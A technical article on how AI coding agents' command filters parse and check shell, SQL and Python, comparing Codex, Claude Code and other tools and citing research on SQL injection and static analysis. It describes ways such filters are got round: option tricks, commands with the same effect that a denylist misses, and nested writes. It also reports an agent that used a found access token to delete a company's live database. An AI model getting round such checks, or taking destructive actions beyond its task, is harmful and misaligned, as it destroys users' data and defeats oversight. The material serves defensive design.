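`gh` is GitHub's command-line program, and `pr` stands for pull request, a proposed change to shared code. The rule lets Codex read one pull request or list them all, but it does not cover `gh pr merge`, which accepts a pull request. A similar rule for `kubectl`, a program for managing software on groups of servers, allows three subcommands that only show information.

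A rule can include examples of commands that it should and should not match. Codex checks these examples when it loads the rules, so a badly written pattern causes an error before Codex applies it to a command. The command `codex execpolicy check` shows which rules match a given command and the strictest decision among them.

Codex also distinguishes a program's name from its location. By default, a rule for `git` does not match `/usr/bin/git`, the full path of the same program on many Linux systems. A setting lets the rule engine try the name if no rule matches the path, and the user can restrict this to listed paths. This restriction matters for allow rules because a file called `git` in another folder could be a different program.

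### How Claude Code applies its rules

Claude Code is a hybrid that uses parsing to find the commands in a script and string matching to check them. It splits more kinds of script than Codex does. It separates commands at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and new lines, removes the launchers described above and compares the text of each part with patterns such as `git push *`.

A compound command runs without asking the user only if every part is allowed, either by a rule or as one of a built-in set of read-only commands. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches, however deeply nested. Anthropic gives the example of `echo "$(git clean -f)"`, where the shell deletes files Git is not tracking before it prints anything. An ask rule for `git clean *` matches the nested command. Codex would not split this line, so its rule for `git clean` would not match.

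The two products also handle redirections differently. For example, `git log > history.txt` writes the project's history to a file instead of the screen. Codex does not split a script that contains a redirection. Claude Code checks the command against its command rules and `history.txt` against its rules for editing files, so permission to run `git log` does not include permission to overwrite any file. *safecmd* similarly converts the file's location to a full path and compares it with a list of permitted places. By default, these are the current folder, the folder for temporary files and a special file that discards whatever a program writes to it.

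Splitting also makes saved approvals narrower. If a user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a rule for `npm test` only, since `git status` needs no approval. The rule then applies to `npm test` whatever commands come before or after it.

Parse-based filters share some weaknesses of keyword filters because the final comparison is still between strings. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* still listed an extra space after `curl` among the variations that a rule for that command would miss. The October version no longer lists extra spaces. Claude Code may now normalise spaces before matching, or someone may have shortened the list.

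Other products combine parsing and string matching in the same way. Zed's *Tool Permissions* describes a code editor that splits chained commands and applies regular expressions to the parts. Its example rule for pushes, `git\s+push`, matches any whitespace between the words. In Visual Studio Code, each rule pairs a command or regular expression with `true` to approve it or `false` to require a person's approval. According to its *Manage approvals and permissions*, the rules approve a compound command only if each part matches a `true` rule and no part matches a `false` one.

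### Why accept only known grammatical forms?

Bash has many ways to run one command inside another or to change a command's words before it runs. As with commands, a filter can use a denylist of grammatical forms considered dangerous and reject those. Visual Studio Code did this with parentheses and backticks. A filter can instead use an allowlist of the forms it can interpret and reject all others.

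As with commands, a gap in the denylist is more dangerous than a gap in the allowlist. The filter treats a form missing from the denylist as ordinary text, so it may approve a command it has parsed incorrectly, and that command may run without anyone noticing. A gap in the allowlist is easier to discover because users complain about the unnecessary questions it causes.

Codex uses an allowlist of syntactic forms. OpenAI's published code names eleven kinds of node that a parse tree may contain, such as a command, a word, a quoted string and a pipeline. It also permits six punctuation tokens, which are the four operators and the two kinds of quotation mark. The program checks each node and stops trying to split the script as soon as it finds one that is not on the list. The list omits the nodes for loops and substitutions, so the program needs no separate rule against them.

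Shell users can attach quoted text directly to unquoted text, as in `notes/"June draft.txt"`, and the shell joins the pieces into one argument. OpenAI added this form to Codex's list of accepted forms in December 2025. Until then, Codex treated any script containing it as a single unit, so allow rules did not apply to some harmless commands, but no allow rule approved a command based on a wrongly joined argument.

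Filters that accept more forms need to be more careful with what they extract. runok's *Compound Commands* lists loops among the forms from which it takes commands. Consider this loop, which prints every text file in a folder:

```
for f in *.txt; do cat "$f"; done
```

The tree contains the simple command `cat "$f"`, but the value of `f` changes on every pass. A filter can safely apply a rule that allows `cat` with any argument. It can't apply a rule that allows `cat` only for `notes.txt`, because the tree doesn't contain the file names. The pseudocode would need to mark that argument as unknown and match it only with rules that accept any value there.

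### Failing closed

A filter fails closed if it blocks the command or asks for approval whenever it cannot analyze the code. The opposite, failing open, often happens by accident. For example, a programmer may write the filter so that a parser crash doesn't interrupt the agent's work, which lets every command that crashes the parser run unchecked.

A parse-based filter has to check explicitly for parse errors, because a parser may return a tree even for faulty code. Tree-sitter does this, marking the faulty parts, because a text editor has to colour a program while someone is still typing it. Codex therefore checks the tree for errors before using it. Claude Code treats `npm test &&`, with nothing after the operator, as unparseable. It does not let a rule that allows `npm *` approve the line, even though the rule would match the text.

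Some inputs take much longer to parse than others, so a filter that must decide quickly needs a time limit. If the time runs out, the filter has no tree to check, just as after a parse error, so it should make the same decision. If it let the command run instead, anyone who could slow the parser down could bypass the filter.

Claude Code asks the user before running any command longer than 10,000 characters, which is the most its analysis will parse. A check of only the first 10,000 characters would miss anything dangerous in the rest, which the shell would also run.

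A filter that fails closed can either ask the user or block the command. Asking works if someone is there to answer. For unattended sessions, Claude Code has a `dontAsk` mode that denies whatever the user has not approved in advance, according to Anthropic. Either way, the filter will hold up some harmless commands, interrupting the user or causing tasks to fail.

A filter can also check the original text in case it splits the command incorrectly. Zed has a few built-in rules against deleting important folders, such as the user's home folder, and checks both the whole command and each part against them. This suits a short list of prohibitions because an extra check can only make the filter stricter. It would not suit allow rules, which could then match a whole line based on its first few words.

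Successful parsing doesn't show that a command is safe. GitHub lists several misuses of its parser, including approving a command merely because the parser found a name in it and skipping the permission rules for a line that contains only one command. A single command with no operators is easy to parse but can still delete a folder.

### Rules on argument lists and rules on text

Argument lists let a rule refer to arguments by position. In Codex, each element of a pattern matches exactly one argument, so `["gh", "pr", "view"]` requires those three words in the first three places. In a text pattern, a `*` can stand for one argument, several arguments or part of one. Claude Code's `git * main` matches any Git command that ends in `main`, such as `git merge main`, with any options in between. Claude Code shows a warning at startup if an allow rule has a `*` before the subcommand, the word that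 determines what the program does.

Text rules are easier to write because a user can copy a command and replace the parts that vary. They also work on text the filter has failed to split, so Zed can use the same patterns for both of its checks.

Neither kind of rule handles an option before the subcommand. Git's option `-C` names the folder to work in, and a dot stands for the current folder, so `git -C . push` does the same as `git push`. The parser produces this list:

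```
["git", "-C", ".", "push"]
```

A rule for `["git", "push"]` compares `push` with `-C` and does not match. The parse is correct, because Git does receive four items, but the filter has no information about Git's own options, which are not part of the shell's grammar. OpenAI documents the same limit with `gh`, where a rule for `gh pr view` does not match when an option that names a project comes between `pr` and `view`.

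To find the subcommand, the filter needs a table of Git's options that records which of them take a value. In `git -C push status`, which shows the state of a folder called `push`, the filter can then skip `-C` and the folder name and take `status` as the subcommand. Searching the whole list for `push` would wrongly match this command and also `git stash push`, which only sets work aside. *fix: unsafe auto-approval of git commands* shows that Codex's code for recognising safe Git commands contains a function that finds the subcommand by skipping options and their values.

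| Command | Text pattern `git push *` | Argument list beginning `git`, `push` | The same, after skipping Git's options |
|---|---|---|---|
| `git push origin main` | match | match | match |
| The same, with two spaces after `git` | no match | match | match |
| `git "push" origin main` | no match | match | match |
| `git -C . push` | no match | no match | match |
| `git -C push status` | no match | no match | no match |
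| `git stash push` | no match | no match | no match |

The last column is correct in every row, but someone has to write and maintain a table of options for each program. That is practical for Git and a few other common tools, and for the rest, an allowlist limits the damage.

A rule that checks only the first few words of a command ignores everything after them, so a rule that allows `git branch` also allows `git branch -D`, which force-deletes a branch. One of Zed's example configurations approves every command that starts with `git branch`, `git status`, `git log` or `git diff`. The `git branch` rule is convenient for listing branches, but it permits more than the other three, which mostly display information.

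A filter with argument lists can also set conditions on the arguments after the command name. An allowlist entry in *safecmd* can include forbidden options, so the filter can allow `find` but reject `find` with `-delete`. An entry can also mark an option that specifies an output file, such as `-o` for the download program `curl`, and *safecmd* then checks that the file is in a permitted location.

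runok can match arguments in any order. One of its examples denies `git push` with `--force`, which can overwrite other people's work on the server, and asks about all other pushes. A rule that looked only at the beginning of the list would catch `git push --force origin main` but miss `git push origin main --force`, although Git treats the two alike.

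## How does parsing work for model-written SQL and Python?

The method for shell commands also works for other languages, but the parse trees differ in how much information they contain. An SQL tree shows the kind of statement and the tables it names, while a Python tree often doesn't show which function a call will run.

### Injection as a change of structure

Researchers used parse trees to check SQL long before language models wrote it. Their problem was SQL injection, in which a visitor types text into a web form and the database treats part of that text as SQL. Suppose a library's website looks up books by number. The programmer has written the whole query except for one value, shown here as a question mark:

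```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE id = ?
```

A visitor who enters `22` gets one title, but one who enters `22 OR 1=1`, the usual textbook example, gets every title in the table because `1=1` is true for every row.

Buehrer, Weide and Sivilotti (2005), in *Using Parse Tree Validation to Prevent SQL Injection Attacks*, compared the query's parse tree before and after the program inserts the visitor's text. For the library query, the trees of the condition look like this:

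```
expected          input: 22         input: 22 OR 1=1

=                 =                 OR
├── id            ├── id            ├── =
└── (value)       └── 22            │   ├── id
                                    │   └── 22
                                    └── =

├── 1

└── 1
```

The input `22` fills the empty place with a single value and changes nothing else. The longer input adds an `OR` and a second comparison, so the trees don't match and the program rejects the query.

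The program surrounds the visitor's text with a random eight-character key, new for each query, so that it can find the text inside the finished query. It also keeps comments in the tree, because otherwise an input could imitate the expected structure and hide the rest of the programmer's query in a comment. The check added 1 to 3 milliseconds per query on a 733 MHz server, since most queries have fewer than 50 tokens.

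*The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications* (Su and Wassermann, 2006) formally defines an input as legitimate if some node of the parse tree covers exactly that input and is of a permitted kind. The input `22` has such a node, the value on the right of the comparison. The input `22 OR 1=1` is an injection because the smallest node that covers all of it, the `OR`, also covers the programmer's `id =`.

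The programmer chooses which kinds of input to permit. Most forms should accept only values, but Bugzilla, a program for tracking software bugs, stores users' search conditions and inserts them into later queries. Bugzilla should therefore accept a whole condition, even one that is always true, but not a second statement added after it. Su and Wassermann's program correctly classified every input in their collected lists of real attacks and legitimate inputs, and took about 3 milliseconds per query.

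### When a model writes the whole query

Both methods depend on a template that a programmer wrote. When a model answers "Which books did we add this week?", it writes the whole query, so the filter has no template to compare it with.

The formal definition doesn't help either. If the filter treats the whole query as input, the node that covers it is the root of the parse tree, so a policy that permits only values rejects every query, and a policy that permits whole statements accepts every valid one. If the filter instead treats the model as the programmer, it counts every query as intended. Su and Wassermann acknowledge that their definition doesn't cover a programmer who deletes a needed table by mistake, which is the kind of error a command filter should catch.

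Buehrer and colleagues point out that when a programmer intends users to supply SQL, running it is by definition not injection. In 2005 they knew of no real web application designed that way, but they could imagine one, a website for learning SQL.

Marking the untrusted parts of a model-written query isn't practical. The model may have drawn on the user's question, a description of the tables and a web page, and the finished query doesn't show which words came from which source.

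A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the templates and letting the model choose among them. For example, models can use pgmcp (2026) to diagnose problems in PostgreSQL databases. An administrator can turn off its free-form queries and leave eight tools for set questions, such as which queries are slow. If the model needs to write its own queries, the filter has to check each query's statement type, the tables it uses and the functions it calls.

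### A read-only rule on a tree

Suppose a model may read the library's database but not change it. A parse-based filter could check each query as follows:

1. Parse the query with the grammar of the database that will run it, and block it if parsing fails.
2. Require exactly one statement, of type `SELECT`.
3. Walk the whole tree, and block the query if any part of it is a statement that writes, such as `INSERT`, `UPDATE` or `DELETE`.
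4. Block the query if it uses a table that is not on the allowlist.
5. Block the query if it calls a function that the rules do not permit.

A reader who has lost a file might cause the model to write this query:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE title = 'How to delete a file'
```

The parser produces this tree:

```
SELECT
├── columns
│   └── title
├── from
│   └── books
└── where
    └── =
        ├── title
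        └── text value: How to delete a file
```

The tree has one `SELECT`, one permitted table and no function calls, so the filter allows the query. The word "delete" is part of a text value, which the database compares with titles and never runs. A keyword filter that searches for `delete` blocks the query, even if it matches only whole words. Su and Wassermann make the same point with `DROP TABLE employee`, which can be a command or quoted text depending on where it appears in the query.

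The third step is necessary because one SQL statement can contain another. In PostgreSQL, a `WITH` clause runs one statement and gives its result a name that the main statement can use:

```
WITH removed AS (DELETE FROM drafts RETURNING title)
SELECT title FROM removed
```

This query empties the table `drafts` and lists the titles that were in it. Its main statement is a `SELECT`, so a filter that checks only that statement allows the query, while a filter that walks the whole parse tree finds the `DELETE`.

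| Query | Search for the word `delete` | Check of the main statement | Check of the whole tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| `SELECT title FROM books` | allow | allow | allow |
| The search for "How to delete a file" | block | allow | allow |
| `DELETE FROM drafts` | block | block | block |
| The `WITH` query above | block | allow | block |

The keyword search does better on the last query than the check of the main statement, so a parse-based filter that checks only the top of the tree can do worse than a keyword search.

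A tree also supports rules about how a query uses a column. *Policy-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Column-Level Access Control in Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes a policy under which a query may use salaries only to calculate a summary. This policy allows `SELECT AVG(salary) FROM staff`, which returns the average, but not `SELECT salary FROM staff`. Both queries name the same column and table and differ only in where `salary` appears in the tree.

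The system in that paper enforces its policy while the model is writing, by blocking continuations that would break it. *GRID* (2026) does the same for statement types, so a model with permission only to select cannot write a `DELETE`. However, *GRID* also includes a proof that left-to-right checks based only on a context-free grammar cannot enforce some policies, including access rules for individual columns. One difficulty is that SQL usually names the columns before the tables they come from. A filter that waits for the finished query has both the column and table names.

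### The rules of current database tools

pgmcp applies a rule much like the one above. It accepts one statement at a time, which must be a `SELECT`, an `EXPLAIN` (which shows how the database would carry out a query) or a `SHOW` (which displays a setting). It rejects any write nested inside the statement, any `SELECT` that locks rows against changes by other users, and `SELECT INTO`, which creates a new table.

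The tool also has a denylist of functions, because a PostgreSQL `SELECT` can call functions that do more than read tables. For example, `setval` changes the counter that numbers new rows, and `pg_sleep` makes the database wait. According to the documentation, both run even in a read-only transaction. The denylist also covers functions that read files, control backups or connect to other databases.

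pgmcp can restrict queries to named schemas, which are groups of tables, but its documentation calls this "a guardrail, not a boundary". The check reads the schema names written in the query. A view, which is a stored query that behaves like a table, may belong to a permitted schema and still take its data from a forbidden one. The query's tree contains only the name of the view. For this reason the developer relies on database permissions to enforce the restriction.

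postgres-mcp (2026), a separate tool for the same database, can also permit writing. It has 23 rules, each of which blocks one group of operations until an administrator turns the rule off. Among them is a rule against a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause:

```
DELETE FROM drafts
DELETE FROM drafts WHERE id = 7
```

The first statement empties the table, and the second removes the rows numbered 7. The filter only has to check whether the `DELETE` node in the tree has a condition attached. Searching for the word `where` would be less reliable, since it can also occur in a text value or a nested query. The tree check doesn't evaluate the condition, though, so a `DELETE` whose condition matches every row also passes.

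postgres-mcp parses queries with PostgreSQL's own parser, so the filter and the database use the same grammar. When a query begins with `EXPLAIN`, the tool applies its rules to the statement inside, much as a shell filter unwraps `timeout`. This matters because `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` runs the statement in order to time it.

Google checks queries differently for BigQuery, its database service for large data sets. When an administrator limits a model to certain groups of tables, Google's *bigquery-execute-sql* tool first has BigQuery analyse the query without running it, and rejects the query if it would use a table outside those groups. The tool also refuses operations whose tables it cannot determine in advance, such as a call to a stored procedure.

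Google Cloud's *MCP Reference* documents two more BigQuery tools, one that accepts only `SELECT` statements and one that runs any statement. An earlier page, Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference*, warned that queries run through the `SELECT`-only tool could still have side effects if they called a remote function or a user-defined Python function.

Lists of statement types and functions need maintenance. Apache Superset, a data exploration program, has a read-only mode based on a general SQL parser that supports many databases. In May 2026 a contributor, sha174n, proposed a fix because the check missed several kinds of statement and some functions that write from inside a `SELECT`. The parser kept some PostgreSQL commands as unanalysed text, which the check did not count as writing. Superset also has a denylist of functions for each database engine, and NVD's *CVE-2026-23969 Detail*, an entry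 in the US government's vulnerability database, records that the default list for one engine was incomplete.

### A Python call as a tree

Python comes with a module, `ast`, that turns code into an abstract syntax tree. This is a parse tree without the punctuation, which the parser no longer needs once it has worked out the structure. The call `scores.clear()` has this tree:

```
expression
└── call
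    ├── function: attribute
    │   ├── object: name "scores"
    │   └── attribute: "clear"
    └── arguments: none
```

`scores . clear ( )` has the same tree as `scores.clear()`. The parser uses the dot and the brackets to find the call, then discards them along with the spaces. Each node records its line and column in the original text, but a rule can ignore those positions. A rule against calling an attribute named `clear` therefore matches both versions.

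The parser makes an indented line a child of the `if` or loop it belongs to, so a rule can distinguish a call that always runs from one that runs only under a condition.

KodeAgent's *Code Security* describes an agent program that first runs `ast.parse` to catch errors such as a missing colon or bracket. Its second check is an allowlist of modules, which are collections of ready-made functions that a program can import. The default list includes `json`, for reading and writing structured data, and `re`, for regular expressions.

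Imports are well suited to rules on trees because an `import` statement must spell out the name of the module. But some powerful functions need no import. The built-in function `open`, for example, can read a file or overwrite it:

```
open("notes.txt", "r")
open("notes.txt", "w")
open("notes.txt", mode)
```

The first line opens the file for reading. The second empties the file and opens it for writing. The third line's effect depends on the value of `mode` when the program reaches it, but the tree contains only the variable's name.

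### Names that Python looks up while running

The word `DELETE` at the start of an SQL statement always means the same thing. In Python, a function's name is an ordinary variable, and the program can make it refer to something else. Here a program imports `remove`, which deletes a file, and gives a new name to one of two functions:

```
from os import remove

tidy = remove if finished else print
tidy("report.txt")
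```

If `finished` is true, the last line deletes `report.txt`. Otherwise it prints the file's name. The line has the same parse tree in both cases, a call to `tidy` with one text value.

A filter can follow simple renamings. If the second line were `tidy = remove`, the filter could record that `tidy` stands for `remove` and apply the rule for deleting files. With the condition in place, the filter has to determine whether `finished` will be true, which may depend on a file, a clock or a reply from another computer. A cautious filter treats both functions as possible and requests confirmation. Such requests become too frequent in larger programs, where functions often receive other functions as arguments or look them up in a table.

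Methods, which are functions attached to an object, cause the same difficulty without any renaming. `scores.clear()` empties a list if `scores` is a list. If `scores` is an event from Python's `threading` module, the call resets a flag that other parts of the program are waiting for. Python determines the object's type when it runs the call, so the tree does not record it, and a rule against `clear` would apply to both.

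SQL has some of this flexibility too, since a view or stored function can contain almost anything. But those definitions are already in the database when the query arrives, so the database can look them up before running it, as BigQuery does in its trial analysis. A Python program can create the relevant values while it runs.

### Checking Python as it runs

A developer can leave part of the check until the code runs and Python has looked up the names. QDash's *Sandboxed Python Execution* describes software that first checks the syntax tree of model-written code, then runs the code with a reduced set of built-in functions and an import function that applies its own restrictions. If the code tries to reach a function in a way that was not visible in the tree, the function may be unavailable. The software also stops the code after five seconds.

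smolagents, a library from the AI company Hugging Face, goes further. Its agents write their actions as Python code, and by default a special executor runs that code in place of the normal Python interpreter. As Hugging Face explains, the executor loads the syntax tree and carries it out operation by operation, applying rules along the way. It refuses to import a module unless the user has put it on a list. When it reaches `tidy("report.txt")`, it has already worked out which function `tidy` refers to, so the uncertainty that troubles a filter before the run has gone.

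The drawback is that the code is already running, so if the tenth operation breaks a rule, the first nine have already taken effect. A command filter in the strict sense checks the whole program before any of it runs, so it could have blocked all ten.

The executor's rules also do little to restrict how a program uses the packages it may import. An older version of Hugging Face's tutorial *Secure code execution* gives the example of a user who permits Pillow, an image-editing package. A program could then fill the disk by saving thousands of images, even though each save is permitted. The executor capped the number of operations to prevent endless loops, but Hugging Face still described it as not fully secure.

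Hugging Face's current documentation is firmer. *Python code executors*, which covers version 1.26.0, states that the local executor "is not a security sandbox" and tells users to run untrusted code in a remote executor. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), a public vulnerability record, reports that attackers could escape the restrictions in version 1.14.0.

### CodeShield, a scan in two stages

CodeShield, a tool from Meta, searches model-written code for weaknesses before anyone uses it. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of several safeguards for agents. CodeShield combines regular expressions with rules for Semgrep, a program that matches patterns against the structure of code, and covers more than 50 types of weakness.

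In one of their examples, a programmer asks an agent to let an application filter its users by email domain. The agent copies a popular piece of code that is open to SQL injection because it joins a visitor's text directly onto a query. CodeShield rejects the code, and the agent revises it until the visitor's text stays separate from the query. CodeShield looks for code that would let a visitor change a query's structure, while Buehrer and colleagues' program catches the change when it happens.

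The scan has two stages:

1. A quick scan, using light pattern matching and static analysis (checking code without running it), takes about 60 milliseconds.
2. If the first stage flags a possible problem, a more thorough static analysis follows, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average.

In Meta's use, the first stage settled about 90% of inputs, typically in under 70 milliseconds total. The design saves time by running the deeper second stage only on code that the first stage flags. The second stage can therefore correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses.

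Meta's researchers measured the tool's accuracy by hand-labelling 50 pieces of model-written code in each of several programming languages as secure or insecure, then comparing their labels with the tool's. Precision, the share of flagged pieces that were insecure, was 96%. Recall, the detection rate for insecure code, was 79%. The test is older than the LlamaFirewall paper. *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) include the same description and figures, so models wrote the tested code in 2023 or earlier.

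These two numbers do not give the false-positive rate, which also depends on how many of the labelled pieces were secure. If nearly all the code in a test is insecure, a tool can reach high precision by flagging pieces at random. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found nearly this result with other static analysers. On one set of tasks, 81.1% to 87.3% of two models' working programs were insecure, and 80.0% to 83.3% of the analysers' flags were correct, which is no better than chance.

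A later test of CodeShield gave lower figures. *STELP* (2026) compares it with the STELP system, which runs only code written in a permitted part of Python's grammar. On a benchmark of malicious and harmless samples, CodeShield blocked 68% of the malicious ones and 7% of the harmless ones, while STELP blocked 100% and 1.9%. The comparison comes from STELP's developers, and it tests detection of malicious code, which does harm when it runs. Meta's test covered insecure code, which contains a weakness that someone could exploit later. Chennabasappa and colleagues list the execution of malicious code among the risks they planned to cover in future versions.

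### How much of the effect is visible?

The three languages differ in how much of a program's effect a filter can determine from its structure:

| Language | Usually visible in the tree | Usually settled elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SQL | type of statement, names of tables and columns, functions called | what views, stored functions and other stored code do |
| Shell | names of programs, arguments written out in full, files named for output | values of variables, matching file names, what each program does with its arguments |
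| Python | imported modules, order and nesting of operations, names used in calls | types of objects, values of variables, which function a name refers to |

SQL is the easiest to judge because it has a limited number of statement types, and each type shows whether the statement reads or writes. The main exceptions are functions and stored code, which a filter can check against an allowlist or look up in the database.

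The shell comes next. Its tree shows which program a line starts and with which arguments, but not what the program does with them.

Python is generally the hardest of the three to judge, but a few lines of arithmetic that import nothing and call only `print` are as easy to judge as a `SELECT`. A filter can use this by accepting only a small part of the language, though it will then refuse many ordinary programs.

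Agents also mix the languages. This shell command runs an SQL query on a database stored in one file:

```
sqlite3 library.db "SELECT title FROM books"
```

A shell parser splits a `sqlite3` command with inline SQL into three items: `sqlite3`, the file name and a string containing the SQL. If the filter recognises `sqlite3` as a program that accepts SQL, it can pass the string to an SQL parser and apply the read-only rule. Otherwise it should ask a person before the command runs.

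## What does parsing miss, and what can cover the gap?

A correct parse tree shows which commands a line contains, but often not whether they are dangerous. A value may not exist until the code runs, or a command that no rule mentions may do the same thing as a forbidden one. The harmful instructions may be in a script or on a remote server. The filter may also parse the line differently from the interpreter. Each gap has a partial remedy, and several don't depend on inspecting the command.

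### Values that exist only when the code runs

In 2015, a bug in the updater for Steam, a game store, deleted users' files. The updater was a shell script that had to clear Steam's own folder before installing a new version, and it kept the folder's location in a variable. Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, reprint the line that did the damage:

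```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

If `STEAMROOT` holds `/opt/steam`, the shell deletes everything in that folder. But when someone started the script from inside its own folder, the step that looked up the location failed and left the variable empty. The line then became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file the user can delete.

The parse tree is the same in both cases: the command `rm`, its options, and an argument made of a variable, a slash and a filename pattern. A filter could stop every `rm` whose argument begins with a variable, but it would also stop the repaired script, which runs the same line only if the variable is not empty. ShellCheck, a popular program that searches shell scripts for common mistakes, warns about the repaired version too.

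*Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* (2019) points out that an unquoted variable can also give a command too many or too few arguments. If `FILE` holds `June notes.txt`, `cat $FILE` looks for two files, `June` and `notes.txt`. If `FILE` is empty, `cat` receives no file name.

### Why no filter can judge every program

Even a filter that knew the value of every variable could not judge all programs correctly. Suppose someone has written a function, `deletes_a_file`, that takes the text of any program and always answers correctly whether running it would delete a file. A programmer could then write the following program, where `my_text` holds the program's own text:

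```
if deletes_a_file(my_text):
    print("finished")
else:
    os.remove("draft.txt")
```

If the function returns yes, the program prints a word and deletes nothing, and if it returns no, the program deletes `draft.txt`. Either answer is wrong, so no such function can exist.

The difficulty also arises with programs that don't examine themselves. For example, a program might do a long calculation and then delete a file. To determine whether it ever reaches the deletion, the filter has to determine whether the calculation ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every calculation.

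Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem covers any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as printing a particular word. No program can decide such a property correctly for all programs. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. A filter can always determine whether a program contains `os.remove`, because it only has to search for it.

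A command filter must classify each program within a limited time, so it will get some wrong. Blocking everything it cannot show to be safe will stop some harmless code, while allowing everything it cannot show to be dangerous will let some dangerous code run. The filter can refer the decision to a person, but the person has no method that works for every program either.

Despite the theorem, a filter can still be right about many particular programs, or about every program in a small enough language. For example, it can work out what a chain of commands with fixed arguments and no loops will do if it has a correct description of each command. This is another reason to accept only a limited set of grammatical forms.

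### Simulating a script before it runs

Software can still find many dangerous cases by simulating a script with some of its values unknown. SaSh, the system that Lazarek and colleagues built, does this for the shell. It analyses the Steam script roughly as follows:

1. It represents the script's location as an unknown string.
2. At the step that moves to the script's folder, it splits the analysis into two paths. The step succeeds on one and fails on the other.
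3. On the failing path, the step produces no output, so SaSh records that `STEAMROOT` is empty.
4. At the `rm` line, it looks up a description of what `rm` does and records the deletion of everything under `/`.
5. It uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold together, to find out whether this path is possible. If so, it reports the line.

In the full script, 342 lines and 83 branching points separate the faulty lookup from the deletion. SaSh found the bug in 4.8 seconds and did not report it in the repaired version.

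SaSh misses some dangers because it is designed to avoid false alarms. Nearly any `rm` with a variable could be disastrous under some circumstances, so a program that reported every such command would be useless. SaSh therefore assumes that commands succeed unless the script branches on their failure, and reports only the dangers that remain.

On 61 real scripts with 116 documented bugs, SaSh found 115, 97 of them within one second, and raised no false alarms on the repaired versions. ShellCheck reported 42 of the bugs. The test somewhat favours SaSh, because Lazarek and colleagues chose the kinds of bug it looks for by reviewing the scripts in the test collection. But SaSh also found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects. These bugs were accidental, and code written to mislead an analysis is likely to be harder to catch.

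### Different commands with the same effect

Suppose a developer wants to stop an agent from reading a file of passwords, so they forbid the usual program for displaying files. An operating system has many other programs that can display a file, including some meant mainly for other jobs. The filter can correctly parse a command that uses one of these programs and still have no rule against it.

Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, measured how often denylists have this problem. They collected 1,709 denylists from public projects that use the coding agents Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode, and examined seven file operations, including reading, writing and deleting. They counted a denylist as incomplete for an operation if it blocked at least one command that performs the operation but missed another. Depending on the operation, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists that tried to block it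 were incomplete.

On a standard Debian Linux system, a denylist would need an average of 217 more commands to block file reading fully, 54 to block deletion, and 3 to block changes to a file's permissions. A complete denylist is therefore realistic for a few narrow operations but would take a lot of work for others. The true numbers may be higher, because the search for missing commands may have missed some.

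Chen and Lin assumed that the agent software matches every rule perfectly. A better parser would therefore not improve these figures.

They confirmed two causes. One is ignorance, as the lists were more likely to miss commands that few people use, except for deletion, where popularity made almost no difference. The other is versatility. People leave a command off the list because they need it for harmless work, even though it can also do what they want to forbid. Commands that could perform several of the seven operations were missing from a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for commands that could perform only one.

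Most of the missed commands have short public help pages that mention the dangerous operation, so a third possible cause, that such uses are obscure, does not explain most of the misses.

Chen and Lin inferred each list's purpose from the commands it blocks. A list that Chen and Lin count as incomplete might satisfy someone who only wanted to catch a model's most likely mistakes. However, one missing command can be enough for a prompt injection attack to succeed.

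### Listing permitted uses

With an allowlist, nobody has to think of every dangerous command in advance, but a program on the list may have uses that its name does not suggest. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) tested the command filters of eight coding agents, each with a policy meant to permit only reading, on 55 commands that use ordinary inspection programs to write a file or start another program. The filters allowed between 9 and 47 of the 55, even where they had parsed the command correctly.

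A stricter allowlist names each permitted program and the ways it may be used. An entry for `ls` might accept the options `-l` and `-a` and any number of folder names, and refer everything else to a person. Li built a filter called ShellPlan with usage rules like these for 20 common programs. An early version without the rules allowed 32 of the 55 commands, and the finished version allowed none.

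Listing permitted uses works better than forbidding particular ones. One of the eight products had hand-written guards for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the 55 commands. A guard against dangerous options is a small denylist, and its author can overlook an option as easily as a command.

These descriptions take work to write, and they have to match the installed version of each program. Li checked 1,213 options against the programs' actual behaviour to see whether ShellPlan correctly identified which ones take a value. The first round found nine errors, and the last found none.

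### Danger in a script or on a server

As with `make clean`, a file in the project determines what `npm test` runs. A filter can also open that file and check its contents. This helps with short scripts in a language the filter can parse, but a script can start another script, download code or assemble commands as it runs.

*Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes a scanner for skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. The scanner does not run the skills, so it cannot recover code that a script downloads or constructs while running. Its developers suggest adding trial runs in a sandbox.

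In one of Li's tests, ShellPlan processed commands from recorded agent sessions under a read-only policy that also permitted `pytest`, which runs a Python project's tests. Of the 398 commands that ShellPlan allowed, 44 had effects that the policy was meant to prevent. All 44 were test runs, and their effects came from the project's own code, so nothing in the text of the commands revealed them.

Some of the relevant code may be on another company's computers. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which provides software to car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the founder's account that the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted it with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider.

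Railway has confirmed the deletion. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains on the company's behalf that the agent was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. Railway's servers accepted the token and carried out the request as they would for any other program.

A shell parser would have split this command into a download program and several strings. One string named the deletion, so a filter with a rule for Railway's requests could have blocked the command. But the request identified the storage only by a number, and nothing in the text showed whether it was a disposable test copy or the live database. A rule strict enough to protect the live database would also have stopped the agent from deleting test copies.

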